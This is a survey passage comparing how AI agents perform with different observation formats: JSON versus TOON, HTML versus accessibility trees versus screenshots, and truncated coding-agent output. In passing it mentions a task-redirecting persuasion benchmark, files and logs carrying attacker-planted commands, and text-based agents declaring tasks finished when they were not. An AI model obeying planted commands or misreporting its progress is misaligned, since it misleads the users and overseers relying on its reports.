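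| Model | Reading only | Reading with rules | Running the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.1% | 91.2% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.1% | 93.2% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek reasoner | 72.3% | 93.3% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.1% | 95.3% | 92.1% |

The rules alone removed most of the errors for the two weakest readers, so those models had mostly misunderstood the filter. Accuracy did not fall as collections grew from 5 to 12 documents, but 12 documents are far too few to test the long lists where programs should help most.

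Gemini did worse when it ran filters than when it read with the rules, because it often changed the filter before running it. On 28% of the items, none of the filters it ran passed a check against the one it had been given. In one case, Gemini put extra quotation marks around a field name, so the database searched for a field that didn't exist. Gemini made eight tool calls and still returned an empty list. Chen and colleagues recommend that the agent's software run the original filter and return the result unaltered.

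Models still struggle to count records by reading them. *OpenQlaw* (2026), a paper on an assistant for analysing microscope images of ultra-thin materials, found that exact counts became much less reliable beyond about 15 records. Rewriting the records in a structured format raised accuracy by only 2 points over the raw text, which was within the margin of error. Having software compute the count from stored records raised accuracy by 58 points over the structured format.

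*The Era by Eon Benchmark* (2026) found a similar split between question types on business records. Nine models averaged 92.6% on simple filtering, but 11.1% on rankings and 6.2% on superlatives, such as finding the longest sales call. The benchmark has only 33 questions, so these averages are rough.

Programs have a less clear effect on whole office tasks. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on two sets of simulated office work, 654 tasks in all. In one condition, the agent called tools one at a time and received each response in its context. In another, it wrote programs that called the same tools and returned only selected results. The programs cut total token use by 15% to 57%, probably because intermediate data stayed out of the context. Opus's score rose by 8 points on one set of tasks, but the other scores changed by 2 points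 or less, mostly downwards.

Agents with only a command line did best, at 67% to 69% on the first set of tasks, compared with about 45% for direct tool calls. A command line lets an agent do much more than parse responses, so this gain is weak evidence about whether agents do better by reading responses or by writing code to process them. It also lets the agent run arbitrary code, and Mak and colleagues recommend it only where that code can be isolated.

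### Responses too long for the context

Some responses don't fit in the context. Kate and colleagues left these out of their tests, although about 20% of the responses they collected would have exceeded a 65,000-token context. One solution is for the agent to read the response in pieces and keep notes, but cutting it into fixed lengths can separate a hotel's name from its price. *TreeAgent* (Gu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) instead cuts between complete records where possible and labels each piece with its place in the hierarchy, such as hotels 40 to 79 under `data`. It also lets the agent look up its earlier notes on related records. Scores improved by an average of 3.61% across four existing agents and inputs of up to a million tokens.

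Another solution is to save the response as a file and let the agent open the parts it needs. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often don't open the file. The agents ran a chemistry simulator and received its long text report either in their context or as a file with a table of contents. When the report was a file, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did not open it in 42% to 60% of runs. Most often they read a smaller file that they had told the simulator to write, which gave the same results with more digits. In one run, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the smaller file gave 2.75065. The agent cut off the extra digits and chose 2.750, which was wrong.

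To rule out differences in the simulations themselves, the researchers stopped GPT-5.2 after a successful simulation and continued from the same point under both conditions. It scored 9.4 points lower when the report was a file. Telling the agents to round correctly didn't help, but telling them to answer from the report did. With that instruction, they answered correctly about 99% of the time when they saw the right value. Claude models showed no detectable loss.

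### YAML, TOON and other compact notations

Several newer notations try to save tokens by removing JSON's repeated keys. The best known is TOON, short for Token-Oriented Object Notation. It declares the keys once and then lists the values, much like a CSV table:

```
hotels[4]{name,price,free_parking,rating}:
  Alder,USD 95,1,8.1
  Birch,USD 120,0,8.9
  Cedar,USD 88,1,7.4
  Dune,USD 141,1,9.2
```

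The saving shrinks if each hotel has its own irregular list of rooms, because those lists don't fit the table. TOON indents nested data like YAML, an older format that replaces most of JSON's brackets with line breaks and indents.

McMillan (2026), in *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems*, ran 9,649 experiments comparing files in YAML, Markdown, JSON and a custom variant of TOON. The files described database tables, and in the main test 11 models used them to write queries. When models searched the files themselves, they scored 75.4% with YAML, 74.9% with Markdown and 72.3% with either JSON or TOON. These differences were not statistically significant. The choice of model mattered far more, with the strongest group averaging 86.0% and the open models 64.6%.

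Format mattered for some of the weaker models. Llama 4 Maverick scored 71% with Markdown and 51% with JSON, while GPT-5.2 stayed between 83% and 85% in every format.

The TOON files were about 25% smaller than the YAML files, yet agents used 38% more tokens with them on average. One reason is that each line of TOON holds more, so every search returned more text. Some models also had trouble choosing search terms. In the worst case, Claude Haiku 4.5 needed 16 searches to find something that took 3 in YAML. McMillan gave the models the same general search advice for every format, and a few examples specific to TOON might reduce the extra token use.

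Compact notations have also performed poorly when agents use them for all communication with tools. *Notation Matters* (Kutschka and Geiger, 2026) tested TOON and TRON on four benchmarks with five configurations of fairly small open models. TRON defines a record's fields once and then refers to that definition. When models only had to read the notation, TOON saved 2% to 18% of tokens and TRON up to 27%. Averaged over the benchmarks, accuracy usually fell, by as much as 9 points with TOON and 14 with TRON.

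TOON could help or hurt the same model, depending on the tasks. With TOON, Mistral Small dropped from 89% to 53% on one group of tasks but gained 13 points on another benchmark.

Writing the notation was harder. When a task required several tool calls at once, accuracy fell to nearly zero for most combinations of model and notation. In longer tasks, the agent had to retry badly written calls, which could use up all the tokens the notation had saved. The two Qwen3 configurations used 8% and 11% more tokens with TOON than with JSON. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (Matveev, 2026) reports that the instructions that teach a model to write TOON also often cancel much of the saving when the output is short.

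A compact notation therefore makes more sense for long, regular tool responses than for the calls the model writes. Larger models may handle both better, but Kutschka and Geiger did not test any.

### Facts passed from agent to agent

In systems with several agents, one agent may read a tool response and pass the facts along a chain of others. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) tested how well facts survive this process. Each brief contained twelve invented facts, such as deadlines and the names of people responsible. Six agents rewrote it in turn, each seeing only the previous agent's message. Zeng compared free prose, prose with an instruction to preserve every detail, JSON with six fixed keys, lists of keys and values, and subject–predicate–object triples.

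With DeepSeek-v4-flash at every step, each format preserved at least 97.3% of the facts. The careful prose preserved all of them and used 143 tokens per message, compared with 194 for JSON.

With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the formats differed much more. Careful prose kept 96.2% of the facts after the first rewrite and 81.7% after the sixth. JSON lost more at the start, when the model had to sort the prose into fields, but then fell only from 80.0% to about 75%. Free prose and triples each lost more than 20 points between the first and sixth rewrites. Fixed keys may help because each fact has a set place in the next message. However, Zeng tested only one format with fixed keys, so the model's familiarity with JSON could also explain the result.

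JSON's stability did not help the small model remove errors. Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one after the third rewrite, and the wrong name was still there at the end of 97% of the JSON chains. Across all formats, the figure ranged from 83% to 100%. Nothing else in the brief revealed the correct name, so the later agents had no way to notice the mistake. An agent that can go back to the original tool response could check the name.

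## Web pages as HTML, accessibility trees or screenshots

Many services offer no tool for an agent to call, so the agent has to use the same web page as a person. It can receive that page as HTML, as an accessibility tree or as a screenshot. HTML is by far the longest, and designers of web agents spent years finding ways to shorten it. Tests from 2026 suggest that shortening it helps weak models but can make strong ones much less accurate.

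### One button in three forms

Suppose a hotel site has a button for booking a room, and a cookie notice covers it. Here is the HTML, with nearly everything else on the page left out:

```
<div class="card" style="position: relative; z-index: 1">
  <button id="41" class="btn" value="dune">Book now</button>
</div>
<div class="notice" style="position: fixed; bottom: 0; z-index: 10">
  <p id="42">We use cookies.</p>
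  <button id="43">Accept</button>
</div>
```

The accessibility tree reduces this to three lines:

```
[41] button 'Book now'
[42] text 'We use cookies.'
[43] button 'Accept'
```

A screenshot would show a grey bar across the bottom of the window, with the top edge of a blue button just visible above it.

The HTML includes the style rules but not the rendered page. To discover that the notice covers the button, the model has to combine the elements' positions with their `z-index` values, which determine which element the browser draws on top. The accessibility tree omits the style rules, so both buttons appear equally easy to click. *A11y-Compressor* (2026), a method for shortening such trees, starts from the related problem that a tree's hierarchy often doesn't match the visual layout.

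The screenshot makes the overlap obvious, but it contains no identifiers, so the agent has to click by pixel coordinates. It also shows only the part of the page visible in the window. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) points out that an agent using screenshots may have to scroll to find a button that a text-based agent already has in its observation.

Some designers draw a numbered box around every clickable element in the screenshot, a technique called set-of-marks. The agent can then refer to an element by its number, but according to *Probe to Act* (2026), the boxes clutter dense pages and can't mark anything missing from the page's code.

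### WebArena and the preference for short observations

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) offers all three forms in one test environment, and designers can limit any of them to the visible part of the page. The environment has working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content-management system, with 812 tasks to complete on them. Agents can click by coordinates or by identifier. An agent that receives the line `[1582] Add to Cart` can answer `click [1582]`, choosing from a list instead of aiming at a spot on the screen. The best agent, based on GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks, and people completed 78.24%.

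Later designers often chose the accessibility tree, mainly because it is shorter than HTML. Pages in WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks, take 40,000 to 500,000 tokens as HTML, more than early models could accept. The survey *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026) lists one system whose raw pages reached 800,000 tokens. Some models can now accept a million tokens, but designers have continued to shorten pages because they expect irrelevant material to distract the model.

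*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) chose the accessibility tree over HTML because HTML is expensive and quickly fills the context of many models, which makes them harder to compare. It also tested adding screenshots. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 13 of 104 tasks with the tree alone and 9 of 105 with both, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

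Extracting only the readable text produces an even shorter observation. *Web$hell* (2026) finds this well suited to gathering information from many pages, but it can remove the attributes an agent needs to operate buttons and input fields.

### HTML helps some models and hurts others

Enomoto and colleagues tested whether shorter observations are still better. The 330 office tasks mentioned earlier come from WorkArena and consist of ten variants each of 33 kinds of task, such as filling in forms, filtering lists and ordering equipment. They run on ServiceNow, a commercial platform for office administration. Agents referred to page elements by identifier, as in `fill('12', 'hello')`.

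The table shows the share of tasks completed. "High" and "low" are settings for how much the model reasons before acting, and Gemini's setting is a token budget.

| Model | Tree | HTML | Tree and screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high | 55.8% | 73.3% | 59.7% |
| GPT-5.1, low | 49.1% | 57.9% | 55.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 67.0% | 53.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 16,384 | 45.5% | 56.7% | 48.5% |
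| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 128 | 28.5% | 34.5% | 32.7% |
| o3-mini, high | 39.7% | 32.1% | – |
| gpt-oss-120b, high | 46.7% | 38.8% | – |
| gpt-oss-20b, high | 46.4% | 27.6% | – |
| gpt-oss-20b, low | 20.0% | 18.2% | – |
| Qwen3-VL 235B Thinking | 45.0% | 39.8% | 44.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.2% | 3.6% | – |
| Tokens per step (GPT-5.1, high) | 6,720 | 56,653 | 7,446 |

With 330 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2.7 points. The largest gains and losses from HTML far exceed that.

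A model's ability to handle long inputs probably predicts the effect of HTML better than its general strength does. Enomoto and colleagues describe the split as one between more and less capable models, using proprietary and open models as stand-ins, but their results don't quite fit that description. With the tree, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored almost the same at their higher reasoning settings. Switching to HTML lowered gpt-oss-20b's score by 19 points and raised Gemini's by 11. The proprietary o3-mini also did worse with HTML, which the researchers attribute to its limited ability to handle long inputs.

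More reasoning increased the benefit of HTML for models that already gained from it. The gain doubled for GPT-5.1, from 8.8 to 17.5 points, and nearly doubled for Gemini. gpt-oss-20b scored 2 points lower with HTML than with the accessibility tree, and more reasoning widened that loss to 19 points, because its score rose by 26 points with the tree but only 9 with HTML.

Adding a screenshot to the accessibility tree raised the proprietary models' scores by 1.2 to 6.7 points. Most of the five differences are too small to trust individually, but all were positive. The screenshot added only about 700 tokens per step. For GPT-5.1 on the low setting, the tree with a screenshot came within about two points of HTML while using roughly an eighth of the tokens.

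### Filters, sorting and order forms

The benefit of HTML came from a few kinds of task. With HTML rather than the accessibility tree, GPT-5.1 on the high setting completed 29 more of the 60 list-filtering tasks, 22 more of the 60 sorting tasks and 10 more of the 40 dashboard chart-reading tasks, but 6 fewer of the 50 form-filling tasks. Of the 48 additional tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed with HTML, 39 were filtering tasks. These counts are converted from the published percentages.

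gpt-oss-20b lost mainly on ordering items from a catalogue, where it completed 37 fewer of 90 tasks, and on forms, where it completed 18 fewer. It gained almost nothing on filtering. (The breakdown for the two Qwen3-VL Thinking models must contain an error. It implies that the larger one lost 111 of the 90 catalogue tasks.)

An agent could therefore switch formats by task, using HTML to filter a list and the accessibility tree to fill in a form. The researchers suggest taking the type of task into account but didn't test an agent that switches formats.

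### Covered buttons and invented identifiers

To find out why the models differed, Enomoto and colleagues counted the actions that the browser rejected. When the models received HTML instead of the accessibility tree, the count fell for GPT-5.1 and Gemini but rose for gpt-oss-20b. Two kinds of error explain much of the difference.

The first is a click that another element intercepts, as the cookie notice would intercept a click on "Book now". Every model examined made fewer of these errors, and the stronger models had the largest drop. The HTML in this study included `z-index` values, so the models may have worked out which elements were covered and dealt with the obstruction first.

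The second kind of error is an action on an identifier that doesn't exist on the page, such as `click('57')` when there is no element 57. These errors rose sharply for gpt-oss-20b but hardly changed for GPT-5.1. Gemini made many more of them with a reasoning budget of 128 tokens, but not with 16,384. A long page contains thousands of elements, and a model that loses track of them seems to invent a plausible identifier.

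The evidence for invented identifiers is fairly direct, since the browser reports that the element is missing. The evidence for the layout explanation is weaker, because nobody removed the `z-index` values to see whether intercepted clicks became more common again, and HTML contains much else that the tree omits.

### Syntax or content

The main comparison also changed two things at once, because the accessibility tree used indentation and the HTML used tags. In the control test described earlier, three models did worse with indented HTML than with tagged HTML. That test also included GPT-5.1 and gave every model the tree in both notations.

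When the tree and HTML used the same notation, each model still scored higher with the same format as before, but the size of the gap changed. With both written in tags, GPT-5.1 scored 60.0% with the tree and 73.3% with HTML, so about a quarter of its original 17.5-point gain came from the notation. With both written in indentation, Gemini's gain from HTML shrank to 2.7 points, or nine tasks, which is within the noise. HTML lowered gpt-oss-20b's score by 20.6 points with tags and 31.5 with indentation.

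The extra content in HTML thus seems to help GPT-5.1 regardless of notation, while Gemini got most of the benefit only when that content kept its usual tags.

### Which parts of the HTML matter

A follow-up by the same team, *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026), investigated which parts of a page the agents use. The researchers took successful runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1, asked each agent to name the parts of the page relevant to its action, removed those parts, and reran the task from that step. If the agent then failed twice, they searched for the smallest removal that still caused an error.

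For this purpose they treated every tag, attribute and piece of text as a separate item. The booking button's items include its tag `button`, its text "Book now" and attributes such as `value="dune"`. In 80% of the 59 cases from WorkArena, removing a single item was enough to make the agent fail, so one missing attribute can cause a failure even on a page of 100,000 tokens.

The critical items differed between benchmarks. Visible text was critical in 18 of the 59 WorkArena cases, the `value` attribute in 13, `id` in 10 and the tag for a drop-down list in 8. On WebLinx, a collection of recorded sessions on many public websites, text was critical in 25 of 42 cases. A rule for shortening pages that works on one site may therefore remove information an agent needs on another.

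These results give little support to the layout explanation. The `style` attribute, which usually holds an element's own layout rules, is not among the five most critical attributes on either benchmark. But the search covered only items the agents had named as relevant, and a model might use layout without mentioning it.

In the follow-up, an open Qwen model took 65.7 seconds per step with full HTML on WorkArena. A pruning program tuned to that benchmark cut this to 30.2 seconds and kept 84% of the original success rate. Asking a second language model to select the relevant elements took 106 seconds per page, longer than a whole step without pruning.

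All the evidence that HTML beats the tree by a wide margin comes from ServiceNow. In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) found almost no difference on copies of an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, where Qwen3-VL 8B completed 24.3% of tasks with HTML and 23.0% with the tree. ServiceNow's pages may be longer and more complex, in which case HTML would help strong models more and hurt weak ones more. The original comparison also covered only tasks of up to 15 steps in which models clicked elements by identifier, and newer models have since replaced the strongest ones it tested.

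### Earlier steps and changes only

An agent also needs to know what it has already done. According to *Probe to Act*, most web agents keep their past actions and reasoning but drop old screenshots and page trees to save tokens. An agent that clicks "Accept" and then receives only the new page may not realize that the notice has disappeared.

Enomoto and colleagues tested agents that also received the trees from up to nine earlier steps, either in full or as a list of the characters that changed from one step to the next.

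| Model | No earlier trees | Nine in full | Nine as changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high | 55.8% | 58.8% | 58.8% |
| o3-mini, high | 39.7% | 43.3% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 128 | 28.5% | 39.4% | 33.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high | 46.7% | 48.5% | 46.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b, high | 46.4% | 48.8% | 49.1% |
| Tokens per step (GPT-5.1, high) | 6,720 | 39,011 | 13,670 |

Full history raised the score in all nine model settings tested. The list of changes raised it in eight, using about a third as many tokens. Most gains were under five points. Agents with history repeated their previous action less often, particularly when they had a small reasoning budget, which probably explains why Gemini gained so much on its smallest budget.

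Recording only the changes saves so much because most actions barely alter a page. *Region4Web* (Kwon and Lee, 2026) analysed recorded sessions on 137 websites and found that, when the user stayed on the same page, 52.9% of actions added or removed no elements and 74.4% changed less than 5% of them.

Kwon and Lee used this finding to shorten the current observation too. When the agent opens a page, small models divide its tree into regions such as a menu or a set of search filters and write a short description of each. The agent then chooses which regions to receive in full. Until the agent leaves the page, the software updates this digest with whatever changed. On WebArena, the method cut GPT-5.1's observations by 30% and raised its success rate from 45.2% to 47.5%. It cut Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's observations by 52% and raised its success rate from 39.4% to 41.6%.

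The gains are small, and GPT-5.1 did worse on two of the five kinds of site. Still, the gains show that a strong model doesn't always need more detail. They are also compatible with the ServiceNow results, because Kwon and Lee started from the accessibility tree and never tested HTML.

The way software describes a change may also matter. *cotomi Act* (2026), a paper on a web agent, reports that plain-language descriptions work better than standard lists of edits. For example, after the agent accepts cookies, "the cookie notice closed" is easier to use than a record of deleted lines.

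Changes between screenshots are useful too, but they are harder to extract. *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that compares the screen before and after each action, then judges whether the action worked. Without the separate comparison step, its success rate fell by 6.7%. When the judging stage received the written description of the changes but no screenshots, accuracy fell by 10.6%. On a crowded screen, a list of scattered changes apparently doesn't show how the page as a whole changed.

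### Agents that work from screenshots alone

Many newer agents use screenshots without an accessibility tree, a setup that Enomoto and colleagues never tested. A screenshot is available for any program on any device, while accessibility trees can be incomplete or missing. Screenshots can also take fewer tokens. *Efficient GUI Agents* cites one screenshot-based system that used 1,196 tokens per step, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for text-based agents.

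Small models do much worse with screenshots than with HTML. In Ishmam and Marino's test, Qwen3-VL 8B dropped from 24.3% with HTML to 0.6% with plain screenshots, and Gemma 3 12B dropped from 15.3% to 8.8%. Each site came in six designs that imitated different eras of the web. Qwen's score ranged from 2.6% to 21.4% across the designs when the screenshots had numbered boxes, but only from 20.4% to 27.8% with HTML, presumably because a redesign changes a page's appearance more than its code.

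Larger models from early 2026 also did much better with text. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, ran three models on 519 tasks across seven websites, with a limit of 40 actions. These are the success rates on the unaltered sites, calculated from the published scores:

| Model | Page as text | Screenshots only |
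|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3% | 10.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.5% | 33.7% |

The best model with text was not the best with screenshots, so a ranking of models in one format is a poor guide to their ranking in the other. Some of the gap between formats may come from the different software that the text and screenshot agents ran on. The limit of 40 actions also penalizes an agent that has to scroll. When the researchers introduced faults into the sites, the screenshot agents got stuck in 57% of their failures, for instance by repeating an action without progress. The text agents more often declared the task finished when it wasn't.

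The newest models do far better from screenshots. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 300 long tasks: 48 on each of six platforms and 12 that combine a computer and a phone. Agents received the current screenshot and the three most recent steps with their screenshots, and had up to 300 steps for most tasks.

| | Web | Linux | iPhone (iOS) | Average of all platforms |
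|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.9% | 74.6% | 75.2% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.5% | 89.6% | 33.3% | 66.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 81.3% | 95.8% | 18.8% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70.8% | 85.4% | 41.7% | 68.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 45.8% | 68.8% | 10.4% | 23.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 25.0% | 50.0% | 12.5% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 1.2% |

GPT-6 Astra beat people on the web by about five tasks, which may be chance, but a screenshot is clearly enough for a strong model to use most websites. The same models did poorly on the iPhone, also working from screenshots, so seeing the screen is only part of the difficulty. Unfamiliar controls such as picker wheels may account for much of the rest.

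Some of the remaining errors come from reading the image, such as clicking a neighbouring button or misreading a crowded document. Others, such as forgetting a copied value or failing to save the result, would probably occur in any format. Shen and colleagues' software can also supply accessibility trees, but they published only screenshot results, so it is unclear whether text would still help these models.

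*EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence, from tests of slightly older models on engineering software. Adding an accessibility tree to the screenshots raised Kimi K3's score, barely changed GPT-5.6 Sol's and lowered Gemini 3.7 Flash's. All three needed fewer steps, but their costs rose by 51% to 148%. The tree helped the agents find controls but didn't show which part of a design to select or which way a feature should face.

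Image size and history length also affected the models differently. All three did best at the full resolution of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels. At 60% of that width and height, GPT-5.6 Sol kept most of its score and cost about 30% less, while Kimi K3's score fell much more. Gemini improved steadily as its history grew from 5 to 15 steps, but Kimi K3 did best with 10. Extending Kimi K3's history to 15 steps raised its cost by about half and lowered its score.

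## Source code and terminal output

A coding agent learns about a software project by running commands and opening files, so it largely chooses its own observations. It receives file excerpts, search results, error messages and test logs, nearly all as plain text. Many projects are too large for the model's context, so the agent's software limits how much of each result the model sees. In 2024, a leading agent did best when it saw 100 lines of a file at a time. Current agents receive much more, and strong models often need no special interface.

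### What a coding agent receives

Suppose a program reports the highest temperature in a building, and the report is wrong. The agent searches for the responsible function and receives the file, the line number and the matching line:

```
./climate.py:212:def hottest(line):
```

It then opens the file at that line:

```
[File: climate.py (640 lines total)]
(211 lines above)
212: def hottest(line):
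213:     readings = line.split(",")
214:     return max(readings)
(426 lines below)
```

The agent's software adds line numbers, so the agent can name a line it wants to change, and counts of hidden lines, so it knows how much of the file it hasn't seen. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, an agent asked to fix failing tests might run them, read the errors, find and read the relevant files, edit the code, and run the tests again.

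Most observations of source code and terminal output are short. *TurnCost* (Kumar and Pandey, 2026) measured 56,164 of them from 600 runs, using two open models with two agent systems. The median was between 118 and 286 tokens, depending on the combination, and very long build logs made up about 1% of the total. Edits returned an average of 787 tokens, compared with 294 for reading files and running commands, because the editor repeats the changed part of the file. The collection excludes runs that reached their step limit, so it may be missing agents that got stuck rereading a long log.

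### The SWE-agent experiments of 2024

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) tested how the interface affects a coding agent's performance. GPT-4 Turbo attempted 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real problem reports about Python packages. A task counted as solved if the package's tests passed after the agent's changes. The agent solved 11.0% of the tasks with an ordinary Linux command line and 18.0% with purpose-built commands for viewing, searching and editing files. The researchers then changed one part of the interface at a time.

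| Part | Standard version (18.0% solved) | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| File viewer | 100 lines | 30 lines: 14.3%; whole file: 12.7% |
| Search | List of up to 50 matches | One match at a time: 12.0%; command line only: 15.7% |
| Editing | Edit command with a syntax check | No syntax check: 15.0%; command line only: 10.3% |
| Earlier observations | Last five in full, older ones cut to a line | All in full: 15.0% |

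With 300 tasks, a score of 18% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

A 30-line window can cut off part of a function or the code it depends on, and scrolling to see the rest uses up some of the agent's $4 budget per task. A whole file includes everything but may surround the relevant lines with thousands of others, which cost money to process and can distract the model. These are plausible reasons why both the smaller window and the whole file led to worse results, but the experiment didn't separate them.

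The explanation for the search results is better documented. When matches arrived one at a time, agents tended to step through all of them, sometimes until they ran out of money or context, and this was worse than having no special search command. The standard version listed up to 50 matches. If there were more, it showed none and prompted the agent to narrow its search. Princeton NLP's *Agent Computer Interface (ACI)*, the project's own guide, recommends simply listing each file that contains a match.

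Keeping every earlier observation lowered the coding agent's score, whereas web agents did better when they received earlier versions of a page. One possible reason is that a coding agent's edits make its old file views inaccurate, so the model may work from outdated code.

### How current agents limit output

The SWE-agent team now offers mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is the command line. It solves over 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench, and the team considers much of the 2024 interface unnecessary for today's more capable models. SWE-bench uses this agent to compare models under the same conditions.

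*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a set of file and search tools with the command line alone on four open models. The tools helped models that were weak at shell commands. Models that were good at shell commands worked about as well with the command line alone and cost less, since they could combine several operations in one command. The file tools also came with automatic checks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of output format. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) found no statistically significant difference in pass rates when Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex had all their tools, only the command line, or only a tool for running code.

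Commercial agents still cap what the model receives, but the caps are much higher than in 2024. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code returns up to 25,000 tokens of a file at once by default. For comparison, 100 lines of Python might take about 1,000 tokens. If the file is longer, the agent gets the first part and a notice explaining how to read the rest. For long command output, it gets a preview and the path of a file containing more. A sample configuration from OpenAI limits each tool output in Codex to 12,000 tokens.

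Some software shortens output much more aggressively. In one run described in *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026), the agent saw 512 characters of a 26,684-character result, and the software saved the rest. *Squeez* (2026) trains a 2-billion-parameter model to find the shortest passage that answers the agent's current question and copy it word for word. Exact copying matters for code because a paraphrased error message may no longer match anything in the project.

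An agent that receives a shortened result needs to know how to get the rest. In Kumar and Pandey's data, the software cut only 0.92% of observations. Agents narrowed their request 76.9% of the time when the notice of a cut included advice, such as searching for a specific term, and 44.0% of the time when it gave no advice, which happened in just 50 cases. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) adapts the advice to each agent's tools, because agents otherwise try recovery methods they don't have.

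Retrieving old observations seems less useful. Fan and colleagues removed bulky older results and gave agents a tool to retrieve them. The agents rarely used the tool, and it didn't improve accuracy. Removing old results helped mainly by preventing the context from overflowing.

### Error messages and test logs

SWE-agent's syntax check rejects an edit that would break the file, then shows the agent the error along with the code before and after the change. At least one edit failed in 51.7% of GPT-4 Turbo's runs on the full benchmark. An agent starting to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failed edit the chance fell to 57.2%. The software built by Fan and colleagues runs a similar check after each edit to a Python file and adds any problems to the tool's response, so the agent can fix a misspelled name before running the tests.

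An unclear message can be worse than a long one. Claude Code's search tool used to return "No files found" when the search pattern was invalid, even if the text was present, so an agent could reasonably conclude that a function didn't exist. The tool now returns the actual error. A command that prints nothing is also ambiguous, so SWE-agent adds a sentence stating that the command succeeded without output.

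Exit codes cause similar confusion. An exit code is a number that a program returns when it finishes, and 0 usually means success. The search program `grep` returns 1 when it finds no match, and Claude Code treats this as a normal result. But it treats a 1 from the comparison program `cmp` as a failure, even though that code only means that two files differ.

An agent that sees only part of a test log can waste many steps. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that ran the same test eight times within nine steps, filtering the output differently as it tried to diagnose two errors. Saving the full log once and searching it would probably have taken fewer steps. Logs and source files can also contain commands planted by an attacker, and limiting the length of the output does not solve that problem.

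### One agent history in four formats

The studies above mostly varied how much an agent sees. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) varied the notation for the agent's whole history, including its reasoning, its commands and their results. They tested base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained as assistants. Such a model receives the beginning of an agent's record and continues it.

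The format that the researchers chose for their main experiments puts the reasoning under a Markdown heading and uses XML tags, which resemble HTML's, for commands and results:

```
<bash>
grep -rn "def hottest" .
</bash>

<observation>
./climate.py:212:def hottest(line):
</observation>
```

The alternatives used only JSON, only Markdown or only XML. Two models attempted 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Verified three times in each format. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt, and Pass@3 is the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts.

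| Model | Format | Pass@1 | Pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | JSON | 4.33% | 13.00% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Markdown | 21.67% | 35.00% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | XML | 27.00% | 38.00% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Markdown and XML | 33.00% | 50.00% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | JSON | 14.67% | 30.00% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | Markdown | 30.67% | 47.00% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | XML | 38.00% | 52.00% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | Markdown and XML | 42.00% | 59.00% |

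JSON's deficit is far too large to be due to chance. Qwen succeeded in 13 of its 300 JSON attempts, each on a different task. The formats rank in the same order for both models, but the mix leads XML by only 4 to 6 points on Pass@1. With 100 tasks, each of those scores has a standard error of roughly 3 to 5 points.

Qin and colleagues suggest that base models struggle to keep a whole record in JSON's rigid structure, while Markdown suits free-form reasoning and XML tags clearly separate commands from results. Escaping may add to the difficulty, since inside a JSON string the search command above becomes `grep -rn \"def hottest\" .` and every line break in code becomes `\n`. The study doesn't report how many JSON runs failed because of malformed output, so it can't confirm either explanation.

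The models also had to write in the format they were reading, and the test doesn't separate the effects of reading and writing. Writing may account for much of the gap, since small models in the TOON and TRON tests had more trouble writing compact notations than reading them.

The models also had help. Each record began with three steps from another model's run, and the software gave one hint if the agent repeated itself or submitted without changing anything. Without the three opening steps, Qwen scored 24% and MiMo 28% with the mixed format, still well above their scores with JSON.

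These results may not apply to the models people normally use, because the study didn't repeat the comparison on models trained as assistants. That training usually includes practice with a particular format for calling tools, often JSON. In McMillan's experiments with files describing databases, GPT-5.2 scored about the same in every format.

### Predicting what code does

An agent can find out what `hottest` does by reading it or by running it. Given the text `9.50,21.50,28.01`, the function seems to split it into three readings and return the highest, 28.01. Running a test shows otherwise:

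```
>   assert hottest("9.50,21.50,28.01") == "28.01"
E   AssertionError: assert '9.50' == '28.01'
```

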